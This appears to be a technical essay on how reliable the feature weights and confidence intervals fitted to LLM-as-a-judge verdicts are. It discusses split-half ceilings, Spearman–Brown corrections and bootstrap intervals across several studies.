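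Cao and colleagues also made the comparison feature by feature. They divided each judge's weights by their mean absolute size, so that a more consistent judge would not appear to weight every feature more heavily. The spread between judges exceeded the 95th percentile of the simulations for 85 of the 87 features, all except depth and friendliness. Chance alone would put about four features above that percentile. The percentile is rough because it comes from only twenty simulations, but for the median feature the observed spread was 2.16 times the simulated average. Sampling error therefore explains only about a fifth of the variance between judges for a typical feature.

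The simulation probably exaggerates how far apart identical judges would be. It draws each judge's verdicts independently, whereas the real judges all saw the same pairs. If most of them prefer a response because of a joke that no feature captures, their fitted weights shift in the same direction. The fitted weights of judges with identical true weights might therefore correlate at more than 0.944, which would make the observed 0.609 even harder to attribute to sampling.

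It's less clear that the differences reflect priorities. The simulation treats every judge's attribute readings as exact. Noisy features distort the weights, so judges that read attributes with different accuracy would get different weights even if they had the same priorities.

Cao and colleagues addressed this by using the same features for every judge, taken from the majority reading of the 19. The weights then correlated at 0.575, slightly less than before. The corrected reliabilities in these fits average 0.92, so removing the sampling error gives a correlation of about 0.63. Unequal reading accuracy is therefore unlikely to be the main cause, though it may still contribute, because the majority reading matches some judges' own readings better than others'.

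Despite the correlation of 0.609, these differences in weights have little effect on how well the fitted model predicts verdicts. When Cao and colleagues kept each judge's own features but replaced its weights with those of Qwen3.5-27B, the share of the judge's verdicts that the fitted model predicted correctly fell from 82.2% to 79.9%.

### Weights from a single source

The pooled weights average over sources as different as Reddit advice and instruction-following tests. Cao and colleagues also fitted weights within each source and estimated a "split-half ceiling" for each, the highest correlation between judges that sampling error allows. These ceilings are far below 0.95. The ceiling is 0.193 for IF-RewardBench (807 pairs) and 0.225 for JudgeBench (617 pairs), and it ranges from 0.384 to 0.780 across the eight sources with 4,000 pairs.

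Cao and colleagues don't state whether these values include the Spearman–Brown correction, but they probably do. For the average judge, half the collection (about 25,000 pairs) gives a correlation of 0.91. If each source had the same noise per pair and the same spread of true weights as the whole collection, the formula would predict an average ceiling of 0.50 with the correction and 0.35 without it. The published ceilings average 0.48. However, uncorrected ceilings could also be this high if the true weights are more spread out within a source than in the pooled data.

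Solving the Spearman–Brown formula for n shows how many times more pairs a reliability of 0.9 would take:

n = 9(1 − r) / r

If the ceilings are corrected, n multiplies the full number of pairs. If they are uncorrected, it multiplies half that number.

| Source | Pairs | Published ceiling | Pairs for 0.9, if corrected | Pairs for 0.9, if uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 4,000 | 0.780 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
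| HH-RLHF (helpfulness and harmlessness) | 4,000 | 0.640 | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| WebGPT (answers based on web searches) | 4,000 | 0.384 | 58,000 | 29,000 |
| RM-Bench | 1,146 | 0.526 | 9,300 | 4,600 |
| IF-RewardBench | 807 | 0.193 | 30,000 | 15,000 |
| JudgeBench | 617 | 0.225 | 19,000 | 9,600 |

HH-RLHF would need about 5 times as many pairs as it has, and WebGPT about 14 times as many. The estimates for the two smallest sources are especially rough, because a small error in a low ceiling changes n a lot. These estimates are for a model with 87 overlapping features, and a model with a dozen features would usually need far fewer pairs.

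The number of pairs only partly explains the differences between ceilings, since RM-Bench has a higher ceiling than WebGPT with less than a third as many pairs. RM-Bench pairs a plain preferred response with a more elaborate, heavily formatted one, which may make the judges' preferences easier to estimate.

The 0.780 for MT-Bench may overstate how stable the weights are. The benchmark has only 80 prompts, so each appears in about 50 of the 4,000 pairs. Unless the split kept all the pairs for a prompt together, the two halves share prompts, and the weights fitted to them will agree more closely than weights fitted to separate sets of prompts would.

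Low reliability can also make judges look more different than they are. Their weights correlate at 0.107 on JudgeBench and 0.175 on MT-Bench. Dividing by the ceilings raises these correlations to 0.47 and 0.22, which reverses their order. Most of the apparent disagreement on JudgeBench could therefore be sampling error, while on MT-Bench the judges seem to weigh the features quite differently. If the ceilings are uncorrected, both adjusted correlations are too high.

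Predictions stabilise with much less data than weights do. In another experiment, Cao and colleagues fitted weights to the sources' own preference labels instead of the judges' verdicts. With nine judges and three sources, accuracy on new pairs improved little beyond 128 to 256 labels. That many labels is enough for a developer who only wants to imitate a set of preferences, but the individual weights would still be too uncertain to interpret.

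### What a split-half comparison leaves out

The judges answered every attribute question in both orders but gave each overall verdict only once, in one order. The correlation between the halves therefore can't separate variation between pairs from variation between calls.

More calls per pair might not help much. If the between-pair share were 0.625, as in the team's running example, even unlimited calls per pair would raise WebGPT's reliability only from 0.384 to about 0.50. A second verdict on every pair would have measured the actual share and added less than 1% to the number of calls, since the features already take 174 calls per pair and judge.

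The single order also hides position effects. If a judge favours the first response by the same amount on every pair, the intercept absorbs the effect, and the correlation leaves out the intercept because it covers only the 87 weights. A judge might also give more credit for detail to the response it reads first. That would change the weight on detail similarly in both halves, so they would still agree. Collecting half of the extra verdicts in the same order and half in the reverse order would separate the effects of chance from those of position.

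A split-half comparison can't detect anything that affects both halves equally, such as the wording of the prompt, bias from noisy features or, here, the selection of pairs. Cao and colleagues screened the collection using the attribute readings or verdicts that Qwen3.5-27B repeated when the order was changed, so unscreened pairs from the same sources might give different weights.

### A stable list with an unstable top three

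Cao and colleagues list each judge's three largest positive weights from the fits in which all the judges share the same features. For Qwen3.5-397B, these are calibration (0.39), strategy quality (0.38) and instruction adherence (0.37).

The list has no intervals, but the simulation with identical weights allows a rough estimate. There, the weight on strategy quality varied between judges with a standard deviation of 0.316 times a judge's mean absolute weight. The mean absolute weight in the shared-feature fits is about 0.08, so the standard error of a single weight is roughly 0.025 if both kinds of fit are similarly noisy. The difference between two weights then has a standard error of about 0.035. If the fit were repeated on another 50,013 pairs, any two neighbours in Qwen3.5-397B's top three would swap places about four times in ten.

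The two largest weights are within 0.03 of each other for 13 of the 19 judges. Their order is more secure for some other judges, such as Gemma-4-31B, which has a weight of 0.52 on instruction adherence and 0.41 on strategy quality, a gap of about three standard errors.

These uncertain rankings are compatible with a reliability of 0.95. Suppose the 87 true weights have a standard deviation of 0.12 and each estimate has a standard error of 0.027. The reliability is then 0.0144 / (0.0144 + 0.0007), or 0.95. It is high because it mostly reflects the contrast between the few large weights and the many near zero. If the first and third weights of Qwen3.5-397B changed places, the old and new lists would still have a correlation of 0.9997.

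Correlating the ranks doesn't solve this problem. In the simulation, ranks were less stable than weights (0.847 against 0.944), because small errors can reorder the many features with weights near zero. A rank correlation also treats a swap between first and second place the same as one between 41st and 42nd. Bootstrap rank intervals, like Kireyev's for the models that book hotels, are a better check.

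Changing the source of the attribute readings can move the weights by much more than sampling error does. The next table compares average weights over the 19 judges when each judge uses its own readings and when all use the majority reading. The weights are again in units of a judge's mean absolute weight.

| Feature | Own readings | Majority readings | Simulated noise for one judge |
|---|---|---|---|
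| Final-answer correctness | 4.29 | 3.26 | 0.37 |
| Strategy quality | 3.20 | 3.88 | 0.32 |
| Instruction adherence | 2.45 | 2.35 | 0.29 |
| Calibration | 1.92 | 3.26 | 0.35 |
| Harmfulness | −5.71 | −2.54 | 0.48 |

With the majority readings, strategy quality overtakes correctness, calibration matches it, and the weight on harmfulness shrinks by more than half. The verdicts are the same in both columns. Sampling error should be smaller in an average over 19 judges than for one judge, so it can't explain these changes. Whether judges appear to value correctness most therefore depends on whose reading of correctness the researcher uses.

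### Intervals in other studies

*Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* gives each feature its own confidence interval. The researchers collected verdicts from GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash on 27,734 pairs, in random order. Their software found 32 features. For each one, they kept the pairs in which the feature was active and fitted a small logistic regression with two predictors: which response had more of the feature, and the difference in length. They then converted the coefficient into a change in win rate,

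Δ = average of σ(α + β + γx) − σ(α + γx)

where x is the standardised length difference, β is the feature's coefficient, γ is the coefficient for length, and α is the intercept. The paper's main text describes this as holding the other features constant, but the formula in the appendix controls only for length, so each Δ can include the effects of correlated features.

To compute the intervals, the researchers resampled the pairs 1,000 times, rescaling the length differences and refitting the regression each time. They had already removed repeated prompts, so pairs in the main data set don't share a prompt and are a suitable unit to resample. But they kept the 32 features fixed, so the intervals leave out the uncertainty in finding them. These are 90% intervals, and for a normal distribution, 95% intervals would be about a fifth wider.

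A rough calculation suggests which reported differences are secure. On average, four of the 32 features are active in a pair, so a typical feature is active in about 3,500 pairs. If these split evenly between the two responses, Δ has a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points. The difference between a judge's Δ and people's has a standard error of about 1.9 points, because the two agree on roughly 70% of pairs. Claude's Δ was about 4 points, or two standard errors, below people's on a feature for answering sensitive requests instead of refusing. That is weak evidence, because 18 features and three judges make 54 comparisons. For responses that emphasise personal growth over emotions and empathy, people's Δ was at least 7 points, or nearly four standard errors, above every judge's.

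The study's significance tests address other questions. A permutation test, corrected for multiple comparisons, checked whether written descriptions matched their features, and 18 of the 32 passed. This result supports the features' names, not the judges' preferences for the features. Other tests confirmed a position effect in all three judges, the largest in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which chose the second response 61.2% of the time. The study reports no repeated calls or split-half comparison.

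One result needs checking for reversed labels before its intervals matter. On Reddit posts about academic and legal questions, GPT-5.1 agreed with Reddit users' preferences only about 30% of the time, while unrelated choices would agree about half the time. In the data Cao and colleagues used, 21 judges matched the preference labels on a broader set of Reddit posts 58% of the time on average. The low figure could come from either real differences between GPT-5.1 and these users or reversed labels. If the labels were reversed, the large gaps the study reports between GPT-5.1 and Reddit users would be wrong, and resampling would repeat the error in every draw.

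*Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* computes a separate reliability for each feature. A judge compares two items and explains in words how they differ. A statistical model then uses many of these explanations to score every item on every feature, with confidence intervals from large-sample theory. A feature's reliability is the share of the spread in its scores that reflects real differences between items. This is again T / (T + E), but calculated across items instead of features. The method drops features whose reliability is below a preset threshold, then refits the model.

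*OSCAR* (2026) is closer to the bootstrap recommended for weights, although it estimates scores for the competing candidates rather than feature weights. It resamples 80 prompts, applies the same draw to the judge's verdicts and to human votes, and refits all three of its models each time. It can therefore give intervals for the differences between models and for each model's accuracy in predicting human votes. Its percentile intervals use only 200 draws, so their endpoints are imprecise.

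A judge can produce narrow intervals and still be inconsistent. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng and colleagues measure a judge's consistency by resampling its verdicts to get an interval for each model's score, then averaging the widths of these intervals. Suppose one judge always repeats its verdicts and prefers a given model on half of 1,000 pairs. The 95% interval for the model's win rate is about 3.1 points on either side of 50%. A second judge has a 90% chance of preferring the model on each pair, so 18% of its verdicts would change on a rerun. Its interval extends only about 1.9 points on either side, because a win rate near 90% varies less from sample to sample than one near 50%. The measure would therefore rate the second judge as more consistent than the first.
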